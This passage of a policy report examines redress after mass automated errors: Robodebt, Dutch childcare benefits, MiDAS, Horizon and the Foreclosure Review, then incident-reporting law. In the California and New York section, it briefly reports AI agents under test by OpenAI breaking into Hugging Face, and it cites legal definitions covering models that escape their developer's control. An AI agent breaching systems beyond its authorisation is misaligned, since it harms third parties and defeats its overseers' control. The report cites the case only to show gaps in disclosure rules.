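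Software had a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials investigated the highest-scoring applications. They often stopped payments and demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Removing the model would not have been enough, because officials and courts were also applying the law far too harshly.

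In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. It sometimes showed that a branch was missing money when it wasn't. In one case, a screen froze during a transfer of £8,000 and the user pressed Enter several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran its branches cover such shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting.

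### Stopping the harm

All four errors continued long after the first clear warnings. In his judgment on the second Robodebt settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) records that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging and that the government had received legal advice against it. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. The government kept it going for almost three more years.

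Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings after about two years. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law in October 2019, two years after the national ombudsman criticised how the tax authority treated parents. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people using evidence from its Horizon software around 2015, but defended the software in court until it lost in 2019.

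These organisations received many complaints but treated each one as a dispute with a person who owed money, so they missed the fault that the complaints had in common. A tribunal that cancels one Robodebt debt helps one person, but the software keeps producing more. A rule that suspended a whole category of automated decisions after, say, ten successful appeals on the same ground would have stopped Robodebt much earlier.

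### Finding the victims

Australia could identify the affected debts most easily because its records showed which ones relied on averaging. Beach puts the total claimed at A$1.763 billion or more, from about 433,000 people.

Michigan had to re-examine its fraud findings. Its first review covered 22,427 automated cases and found no fraud in 93% of them, the figure people usually quote. A fuller review rejected 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrongful findings. The error rate was roughly half as high when a person was involved, but still far too high for accusations of fraud.

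The Netherlands asked parents to come forward, and a letter on the website of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, says the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. It recognised 43,753 people as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house. The government used a quick test to decide whom to pay early, then carried out a full assessment. The quick test turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all victims.

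The full assessment may have led to the opposite mistake. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation because officials could not show that they had written to them before stopping their benefits. If NRC is right, these payments came to at least €600 million. The junior finance minister, Sandra Palmen, rejects the claim in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argues that the mailing records prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Checking would require reassessing every parent, which she refuses to do, and recognised victims can keep their money.

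She is probably right not to reopen the cases, even if NRC's number is accurate. The state lost track of its own evidence, and a second investigation would burden the people the first one harmed. But the dispute shows how expensive poor records can be. With complete files, officials could have excluded wrong claims without asking parents to prove anything.

The victims of Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, were the hardest to find. Court records identified the sub-postmasters who had been convicted, but many others quietly used their savings to cover shortfalls that Horizon had falsely reported, sometimes more than 20 years ago. The Post Office eventually wrote to former sub-postmasters to invite claims.

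### Refunds and cleared names

Refunding money is the simplest part of redress, since the government knows how much it took. Australia had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the unlawful debts. Michigan refunded about $21 million. However, a refund doesn't compensate people for what happened while the government had their money, such as missed rent payments.

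Horizon's victims also needed their convictions overturned. By early 2024, the courts had done this for only about 100 of the more than 900 people convicted. Some victims had died, and others did not want to face another court. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed all at once the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met criteria such as the type of offence and the dates. Scotland passed its own version weeks later.

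This was a batch reversal, like those firms can use for wrongful bans. Parliament knew that some of the people it cleared might really have stolen money, but judged this less bad than leaving hundreds of innocent people with criminal records. To deter guilty people from claiming compensation, the government required claimants to first sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. Anyone who lied could face prosecution for fraud.

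Many lawyers disliked the law because it let politicians overrule the courts. That's a serious objection, since a future parliament could use the precedent for worse purposes. But the courts had been too slow to correct a mass error that they had helped cause by trusting the software.

### What the victims received

The first Robodebt settlement, approved in June 2021, is often described as worth A$1.2 billion, most of which was refunds and cancelled debts. The compensation was about A$112 million, or less than A$300 each if all 381,000 people who had paid shared it equally.

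The judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or recklessly ignored the possibility. Because of this evidence, two victims sought to overturn the settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which more than quadrupled the compensation for the same error.

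The government will also pay up to A$60 million to run the scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The company that funded the appeal gets A$35 million of the victims' A$475 million. Lawyers, administrators and the funder could therefore receive about a fifth of the A$548.5 million total.

Victims can choose how to claim the rest. Those whose money the government took can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for some other kinds of distress. People who became mentally ill after a partner or close relative died can also claim if the false debt contributed to the death, but only through individual assessment.

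Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. After the funder's share, the average is roughly A$3,500 per person.

In Michigan, victims had to go to court for the right to claim anything beyond a refund. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that the deadline for suing ran from when the state took their money, not from when it first accused them. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The lawsuit concerned people whose property the state had seized, so fewer than 40,000 people shared the money, and payments could average more than $500 each before legal fees.

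The Dutch government was much more generous. In December 2020 it promised at least €30,000 to every recognised victim. About 60% received exactly that, and the average after the full assessment was €40,400. Parents with larger losses can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The government expects about 26,000 claims in total.

The Dutch scheme has got stuck on these further claims. The committee that calculated each parent's actual loss would have needed another 10 to 20 years to finish, by the government's account, so the government moved most parents to two quicker routes that rely on standard amounts. One is a government website, MijnHerstel, and the other is SGH, a foundation where parents tell their story to a trained listener. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month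 and needed to complete 675. SGH had about 7,250 claims in July, which would take two years at that rate even if nobody else applied. In September, the MP Moinat cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claim (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026).

The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion. It aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that date, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), and each extra year costs about €200 million. The group of claimants may also grow. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for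 harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling.

Britain also lets people choose between a fixed sum and an assessment of their losses. The fixed sum is £600,000 for people with quashed convictions and £75,000 for most people without a conviction. The British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts the total paid at about £1,666 million, to more than 13,300 people, up from £892 million to about 6,200 people at the end of March 2025. The number of people paid more than doubled in those 16 months, probably in large part because of the fixed offers.

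### Who checks the result

| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the harm | 2019, after more than four years | 2019, when the court changed its reading of the law | 2015, after about two years | Prosecutions ended around 2015, after about 16 years |
| Finding victims | Government records | Parents apply | Agency reviews its fraud findings | Court records, letters and applications |
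| Refunding | Unlawful debts repaid | Part of a larger payment | About $21 million | Part of a larger payment |
| Compensating | A$112 million, then A$475 million | At least €30,000 each | $20 million | £75,000 or £600,000, or an assessed amount |
| Checking | Federal Court and Royal Commission | Parliament and courts | Courts and state auditor | Public inquiry and published payment data |

Outside checks made a large difference in Australia. The court appointed independent lawyers to examine the second settlement on behalf of the victims, and the administrator must report its costs every quarter.

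Dutch courts have tried to make the government decide cases faster by setting deadlines, with a financial penalty for each one missed. By the end of 2025 they had set the redress agency 17,937 such deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A fine can give an organisation a reason to meet a deadline, but the organisation still needs enough trained assessors to do so, and processing the penalties takes staff time.

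Most of these checks measure money and speed. When MPs asked how many Dutch parents had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number. It has started a satisfaction survey, but only for parents who use MijnHerstel. A scheme could instead ask a random sample of victims, a year after payment, whether they still have debts, illness or a damaged record because of the error.

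### Fixed sums or individual assessment

Paying everyone a fixed sum is quick but imprecise. Assessing each person's loss allows payments to match it, but is slow and expensive. The right choice depends on how much the losses vary and how much each assessment costs.

In a hypothetical case, a government has to compensate 10,000 victims. Of these, 8,000 lost €1,000 each, 1,900 lost €10,000 each and 100 lost €200,000 each, so the total loss is €47 million. Assessing one victim's loss costs €3,000, and the staff can complete 300 assessments a month, as SGH does. The government could pay everyone the average loss of €4,700, assess everyone, or let each person choose between €2,000 and an assessment.

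| Method | Total cost | Time to finish assessments | Who is underpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,700 for everyone | €47 million | None needed | 2,000 people, by €29.6 million in total |
| Assess everyone | €77 million | 33 months | Nobody |
| Choice of €2,000 or assessment | €61 million | 7 months | Nobody, if everyone chooses well |

The third method overpays 8,000 people by €1,000 each, but assessing them would have cost three times as much. It also clears the queue for the people with serious losses, who get their money more than two years sooner.

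More generally, let L be a person's loss, F the fixed sum, c the cost of assessing the claim, and h what claiming would cost the victim in time, stress and waiting. The government saves money by paying F when F < L + c. The victim is better off accepting when F > L − h. Both sides therefore gain from a fixed sum in the range

L − h < F < L + c.

For someone who lost €1,000, with h at €500, any offer between €500 and €4,000 works. This wide range is why modest overpayment is usually sensible.

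A fixed sum can underpay people who need money quickly. Suppose someone has lost £200,000 and is about to lose her home, and an assessment would take two years. If waiting would cost her £150,000, she will accept any offer above £50,000, so she will take £75,000 and give up £125,000. Her acceptance doesn't prove the offer was fair, because the people with the largest losses are often the least able to wait. An early payment on account, which doesn't end the claim, would reduce the pressure on her, as would independent advice. In July 2025 the chair of the Horizon inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, recommended free legal advice for people deciding between the fixed sum and an assessment.

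The Dutch €30,000 payment is a minimum, so parents can accept it and still claim more. But only 3,337 recognised victims took the money and skipped the full assessment, so the government still had to assess tens of thousands of cases, which took until the end of 2025. The Robodebt and Horizon schemes make people choose between accepting the payment offered and seeking more. This closes most cases sooner, but a bad choice costs people much more.

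Individual assessment can also be less accurate than it sounds, because it measures only the losses that people can prove. According to figures that Dutch MPs cited in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), parents received an average of €72,937 through SGH but about €26,000 from the committee that calculated actual loss. The two groups may have had different losses, and SGH may be too generous, but the gap could also arise if many parents had lost their paperwork. An objector to the Robodebt settlement raised a similar problem of proof, arguing to the court that people in severe hardship could not afford the medical help that would have documented their illness.

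Speed also matters less to some victims than officials expect. MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long, and some regions have a queue before it begins. Both use the same principles to set the amounts, yet four in five parents choose SGH. SGH's higher average payments may attract them, or they may not want to deal with the government that wronged them. Many probably also want someone to listen to what happened.

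The administrative costs are easier to measure. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June* (2026) records £126.1 million in legal costs for running the schemes, excluding the claimants' own lawyers. These costs came to 9% of payments in the largest scheme, for people who had paid to cover false shortfalls, and 26% in an earlier scheme for people whose convictions the courts had overturned. The earlier scheme handled fewer and more complicated claims, so the difference shows how quickly costs rise with complexity, but not what assessment alone costs.

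### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The largest test of individual assessment was in American banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other mortgage servicers (firms that collect mortgage payments) repossessed a huge number of homes. Some of their employees signed thousands of legal statements without reading them, a practice known as robo-signing. Although people did the signing, they repeated the same mistake in case after case, much as a faulty program would.

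In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 large mortgage servicers to pay for a review of foreclosure cases from 2009 and 2010. Independent consultants were to find errors in the files and calculate what each borrower had lost. More than four million borrowers were eligible, but many ignored the letters offering a review. The letters were hard to read and looked to some people like a scam.

By the end of 2012 the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion, most of the reviews were unfinished and no borrower had received any money. In January 2013 the regulators ended most of the reviews and agreed on payments by category. The servicers sorted borrowers by facts that were easy to check, such as how far the repossession had gone and whether the borrower had asked for easier terms. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. About 4.2 million people shared $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $860.

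The consultants earned more than half as much as all the borrowers together received. Within each category, borrowers whom a servicer had wronged received the same amount as those it had treated correctly. A family that had wrongly lost its home could receive far less than the home was worth, while other families received a few hundred dollars even though their servicer had made no error.

Individual assessment may not work for millions of people, but the review also had problems that a better design could have avoided. The servicers chose the consultants, who earned more the longer the work took. The consultants used different methods, so two borrowers with the same complaint could get different answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the complexity of the reviews and the regulators' weak supervision.

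The regulators could also have found out early whether the plan was affordable by starting with random samples, as in a lookback review. Suppose they had divided the borrowers into ten groups and examined 2,000 files in each. Even at $10,000 a file, this would have cost $200 million, a tenth of what they spent. They would have learned which groups had many serious errors and which had few. They could then have sent small payments to the low-risk groups and individually assessed only the people who had probably lost their homes by mistake.

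The final payments reached millions of people within months, which the reviews had not done in almost two years. But flat payments work much better as the first stage of a plan than as a last resort after the money for investigation has run out.

### What private firms can copy

Firms can copy the choice between a fixed sum and an assessment almost exactly. Discord's bug wrongly banned up to 8,400 people. Paying them $30 in cash each would have cost about $250,000, while assessing every case at $100 each would have cost $840,000 before any compensation. If 2% had business losses worth assessing, those 168 assessments would have added $16,800, plus whatever the firm owed those users.

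Robodebt also shows why firms should pay the basic sum automatically. Unlike its first settlement, the second required victims to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that people who missed the deadline of 6 March 2026 would get nothing, although the court later accepted those who had registered by 15 May. The 125,000 who registered are at most 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government, so the wrongdoer gains when victims don't respond.

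Robodebt's two settlements also suggest that a firm should explain what went wrong before it asks people to give up their claims. Victims can't judge an offer if they don't know whether the firm ignored warnings. A regulator or court could require this explanation, and could let people reopen a settlement if the firm had withheld important documents. Firms would object to the uncertainty, but they could avoid most of it by disclosing the documents at the start.

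The Independent Foreclosure Review is the closest precedent for private firms, because private firms caused the harm and paid for the review. It suggests that a regulator should choose the reviewers, set one method for all of them and pay a fixed price per case or per sample.

Other parts of these schemes work only because a government runs them. The Dutch state can budget €11.3 billion and raise taxes if it needs more. Meta could afford a scheme of that size, but a small platform would go bankrupt, and the users it wronged would have to claim their money alongside its other creditors. Compulsory insurance could help, as it does for car accidents, though insurers would need reliable estimates of error rates to set premiums.

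Governments can also bind people who had nothing to do with the error. Dutch law barred creditors from collecting victims' debts for a year, and the tax authority agreed not to count the compensation as taxable wealth. But a government can do this only within its own borders. The Dutch finance ministry supports about 1,700 affected parents in 45 other countries, where creditors don't have to wait and the compensation can make people lose local benefits. A global platform would face that problem everywhere, since it can't change any country's laws.

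If a platform's false report led to a criminal conviction, the platform could withdraw its accusation, hand over its evidence and pay for a lawyer, but only a court or a legislature could overturn the conviction.

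## Telling affected people, regulators and the public

People can appeal, claim a refund or register for a settlement only if they know that an error affected them, and some, like the journalist Jo Elvin, find out only by luck. A firm that finds a mass error therefore has to tell the people it wronged, its regulators and the public, and each needs different information.

### What each audience needs

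An affected person needs to know what happened and what to do next. If a platform had wrongly banned someone for child sexual exploitation, a good message might read:

> On 12 May our software closed your account by mistake. You had not broken any rule. We reopened the account on 3 July and deleted the accusation from our records. We had also reported you to the police, and on 4 July we told them that the report was wrong. If you lost money, you can claim it from us until 31 December.

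Ryan, the former teacher, needed the second sentence most, because "We have restored your account" would leave open whether the firm had cleared him or merely let him off.

A regulator needs the cause, the extent and the correction, in enough detail to check them. On the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a firm would report the date of the incident, the date it detected the incident and the date it realised it had to report it. The gap between the first two dates, which would be about two months for Discord's mistaken bans, is a good measure of how well a firm monitors its software. A regulator should also ask how the firm searched for victims, because a firm that searched badly may wrongly believe it has restored everyone.

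The public includes customers choosing between services, researchers, and other firms that use the same software. They need enough detail to judge the firm and avoid repeating its mistake, but not names or raw logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that reporting in other safety-critical industries has helped people learn from failures and hold organisations to account, but that nobody has yet set up AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

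### How firms respond to AI incidents

The most detailed figures on what happens after AI goes wrong come from Xiao and colleagues. They studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation, drawn mostly from news reports.

Three researchers went through the entries and noted what anyone had done about the harm. They identified 671 incidents with a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation with consequences. From a random sample of 200 of these, they built a taxonomy of ten kinds of action, grouped under four goals. They found no new kinds when they checked 20 more incidents.

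OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then coded the full set. It extracted who had done what from each incident's summary and linked articles, and marked whether each of the ten actions had occurred.

| Goal | Action | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement (54%) | Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| | Public outcry | 9% |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 34% |
| | Lawsuit | 17% |
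| Remedy (15%) | Fines, criminal charges or dismissals | 11% |
| | Compensation | 6% |
| Reform (28%) | Removing content or recalling a product | 11% |
| | Changing the AI system's design | 11% |
| | Changing a law or policy | 7% |
| | Withdrawing a product or feature | 4% |

Those responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents, while victims received compensation in 65. Many of the statements disclosed very little, and the category includes denials and excuses as well as full explanations of the fault. Promises to investigate don't always lead to disclosure either. The chief executive of the software company Figma ordered a review of an AI feature that people suspected of copying designs, but the company never fully disclosed the findings.

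The 15% for remedy includes fines and dismissals, which give victims nothing. The taxonomy also has no category for reversing a wrongful decision, so the study is a better guide to apologies and money than to restoration. For example, a firm that gave 8,000 people their accounts back without paying them might not be counted under remedy.

Human coders checked 200 of the model's results, 20 for each kind of action. The model matched them 87% of the time on whether an action had occurred and 79% of the time on who had taken it. For compensation it got 16 out of 20 right. The checkers had deliberately balanced each sample, with ten cases of the action and ten without, so four mistakes could change the overall figure a lot. If the model had imagined four of the ten payments it reported, the true share of incidents with compensation would be about

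0.6 × 6.1% ≈ 3.7%.

If it had instead missed four of ten real payments, the true share would be about

6.1% / 0.6 ≈ 10.2%.

Compensation is rare in either case, but the 6% is only approximate.

### What press reports leave out

A database built from news reports contains the incidents that journalists found interesting. It will have more deepfakes of celebrities than wrongly hidden comments. It probably also overstates how often firms speak publicly about their errors, because reporters ask them for comment. Suppose firms make 1,000 mass errors and the press covers 100 of them. If firms make public statements about 51 of those and 20 of the other 900, they have spoken about 7% of their errors, but the rate in a press database would be 51%.

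The bias can also run the other way. If a firm emails every victim an apology and a refund, journalists may never hear about it. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents. Their study uses only the first article linked to each incident, so it would miss a settlement that came years later. They found denial or avoidance in only 288 of about 24,000 labelled responses, roughly 1%, but they counted avoidance only where an article explicitly reported it, so the figure leaves out any that went unreported.

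*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a much stricter measure. It examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging official responses in 2023. An official response is a public acknowledgement by whoever built or ran the system. Only 48 incidents had one, and the share among new incidents was 5.8%. Much of the gap between this figure and 51% comes from the definitions, since a firm can make a statement without acknowledging anything.

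Richards and her co-authors also found that firms weren't more likely to respond when it was clear who was responsible. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and run the system. The researchers found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. Two Google cases fit this pattern. The company published a technical explanation after deleting the pension fund UniSuper's systems, but gave Mark, the father in San Francisco, no further explanation when it first rejected his appeal.

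Databases can also get the facts wrong when the firm hasn't given a good account. According to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, a machine-written entry, Discord's false matches bypassed human review. Discord said reviewers had cleared the users, but the software had not applied their decisions.

### When firms must report an error

Several laws require firms to report some kinds of failure, but few of them were written with wrongful bans in mind.

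| Law | Whom the firm must tell | How fast | Does a mass wrongful ban count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Doubtful, unless data is lost |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Each affected person | Without undue delay | Only if it is a data breach that puts people at high risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The national market surveillance authority, in most cases | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | Not on social media; possibly for benefits, jobs or credit |
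| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person who asks | No fixed deadline | Not on social media; possibly for benefits, jobs or credit |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers accidental destruction and loss as well as theft. If a European pension fund lost its members' records as UniSuper did, it would have to tell its data protection authority unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell each member in plain language what had happened, what the consequences might be and what it was doing about them. It could make a public announcement instead if individual messages would take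 disproportionate effort. The cloud company would have to tell the fund, but not the members.

A wrongful ban fits this definition less well, because the loss has to result from a breach of security. After a bug closes 8,000 accounts, the firm still holds the data and can say that its security worked. The users could reply that the bug cut them off from their own messages, much as an outage would, and European data protection authorities treat some temporary losses of access as breaches. Their case would be stronger if the firm had erased the accounts, though the firm could still answer that it deleted the data on purpose because it believed the ban was right.

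The duty may also become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring firms to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, and giving them 96 hours to do so.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, firms that develop "high-risk" AI systems or market them under their own name, known as providers, must report serious incidents. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). A provider has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most severe or widespread cases, according to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for developers. The first report can be incomplete.

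The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits, but not social media moderation, so Meta could wrongly ban a million people without having to report it under Article 73. A provider whose AI system wrongly stopped 10,000 people's benefits would probably have to report that, as long as the error infringed their fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance counts such infringements only if they are significant and large-scale, and a mass error should easily meet the second condition.

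The Act would still not cover some of the worst automated errors, because it excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed about 433,000 people using a simple averaging formula, so it would probably fall outside the Act. The Act would more likely cover the model that scored Dutch childcare benefit applications for risk.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, not the one that built it. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone.

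It is unclear whether anyone can use these two articles yet. The AI Act generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the section that determines which systems count as high-risk. That section now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

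The amendment doesn't postpone Articles 73 and 86 themselves, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the reporting duty as already in force for AI in regulated products. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office whose AI wrongly stopped payments this winter could therefore argue that it didn't have to explain the decisions to anyone and that the system's provider didn't have to report them. That argument seems strong enough that victims shouldn't count on either article before December 2027.

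Even then, people have to ask for the explanation, and they have little reason to ask if they don't know that AI was involved. The provisions that the EU postponed include a separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case.

The amendment does strengthen supervision of the largest firms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now supervises AI built into very large platforms and receives their serious-incident reports. The Office can order a firm to keep relevant data and must publish its decisions when it finds a violation. Victims might later be able to use the data and decisions as evidence, though any fines go to the EU's budget.

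### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are aimed at disasters. Neither would require a company to report that it had wrongly banned ten million people. They require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or one that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from catastrophic risks. California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from certain kinds of dangerous behaviour by a model.

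Neither law requires a developer to notify victims. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, so a victim couldn't read a report even if one existed.

Serious incidents can also fall outside the reporting rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable under the EU's rules but warn that future incidents may not be. Given this uncertainty about reporting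 a break-in between companies, it is unsurprising that nobody has to report a wave of mistaken bans.

### Whether the laws reach victims

These laws mostly require firms to inform authorities. Of the six duties in the table, only the GDPR's Article 34 makes a firm contact victims without being asked, and Article 86 of the AI Act helps only those who ask. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust, but does not list helping victims to claim.

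Some laws require firms to notify people individually of decisions against them. Platforms in the EU must give banned users a statement of reasons, and American lenders must notify applicants they refuse because of a credit report. Firms send these notices when they make the decision, but the law generally does not require them to contact the same people again if they later discover that it was wrong.

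Informing an authority first sometimes makes sense, because a firm may know within a day that its software has failed but need weeks to work out who was affected. The authority can also pass information on. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can obtain documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority. That could help them act for a group of victims, but only if they have enough staff and somebody has filed a report.

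Individual notices are worthwhile when an error made someone lose an account, money or data, or left an accusation on their record. Firms already write to millions of people after data leaks, so the number of recipients is a weak excuse for not notifying them. A duty to notify people of every error would go too far, because users would stop reading the messages if platforms wrote to them about each comment hidden for ten minutes.

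### What a useful public account contains

The AI Incident Database expects an official response at least to acknowledge the incident directly, as Richards and colleagues explain. It may also cover what happened, why, and what the firm is doing to prevent it from happening again. After a mass error, people need more than this to judge whether the firm has put things right:

- when the fault began, when the firm noticed it and when the harm stopped
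- what the software did wrong, in terms that a non-engineer can follow
- how many people it affected, how the firm counted them and how uncertain the number is
- how many have everything back, how many don't, and why
- whether the error hit some groups harder than others
- what people should do if they think it affected them but have received no message
- what the firm has changed, and when it will publish an update

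Firms have the most reason to leave out the fourth item. A statement such as "We have restored 8,150 of 8,400 accounts, and we deleted the data of the other 250" is embarrassing, but it lets those 250 people know that they should file a claim instead of waiting.

A firm should also put the largest figure first, because others may quote only the opening of its explanation. The AI Incident Database reproduces only the opening of Discord's explanation, which covers the 200 weekend bans, so a reader who sees nothing else will think the error was about a fortieth of its real size.

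### Why firms stay silent

Firms worry that admitting an error will bring lawsuits, and sometimes they are right. In the earlier example of a faulty classifier, 100,000 people lost €50 each, 1% of them claimed, and the firm paid €30,000. If it wrote to all of them and 10% claimed, it would pay

100,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × €50 = €300,000.

The firm saves €270,000 by staying silent. If it has a one in five chance of getting caught, the penalty for hiding the error would have to exceed €1.35 million to make disclosure cheaper.

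Experience in medicine is more encouraging. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new lawsuits then fell by about two-thirds, though other changes may explain part of the fall. Firms shouldn't expect the same result when they disclose software errors. Injured patients usually know that something went wrong, so an honest explanation can settle a dispute that would have happened anyway. Many victims of a software error would never complain if nobody told them about it, so disclosure creates new claims. This is a good reason to require disclosure rather than rely on firms to volunteer it, since the claims are for losses the firms caused.

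The law can make it less risky for a firm to be honest with a regulator. The European Commission has clarified that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the facts in a report can still hurt a firm if they reach a court. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns of civil claims from affected users as well as fines for failing to report.

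Firms also say that explaining their systems would help offenders evade them. This is a serious concern for some details, such as how closely a picture must match a known illegal image, because criminals could alter their pictures just enough to get through. But a false positive means the system caught too much, so learning that Discord's software flagged chessboards doesn't tell anyone how to hide a picture of abuse. A firm can publish the kind of mistake, the dates and the numbers, and give the exact settings only to a regulator.

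Keeping quiet about an error can protect offenders' victims in this way, but it can also harm the people the error affects, including other firms' users. Popchanovska and colleagues describe corporate denial as friction that delays the information regulators, courts and the public need to stop a harm. If two platforms use the same image-matching software and one finds a fault but hides it, the other will go on banning innocent people.

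The last common reason is that the firm doesn't yet know how many people it affected. A wrong number can mislead people, and a firm that raises its estimate three times looks dishonest even if it was only being careful. The GDPR and the AI Act both address this by letting firms send an incomplete report and add to it later. A firm can do the same in public by saying that it has found 200 mistaken bans, is checking every ban since May and will publish a new figure on Friday. Someone locked out since May would then know that the same error might have caused their ban, and could tell a client or employer while they waited.

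## When AI agents cause the damage

An AI agent carries out tasks by acting on software, accounts or data, often without a person approving each step. Its mistakes can be harder to put right than a wrongful account ban. When Meta bans someone by mistake, it can reverse most of the changes because they are in its own records. An agent that arranges a business trip may change records at an airline, a hotel and a bank, and the firm that runs the agent controls none of those records.

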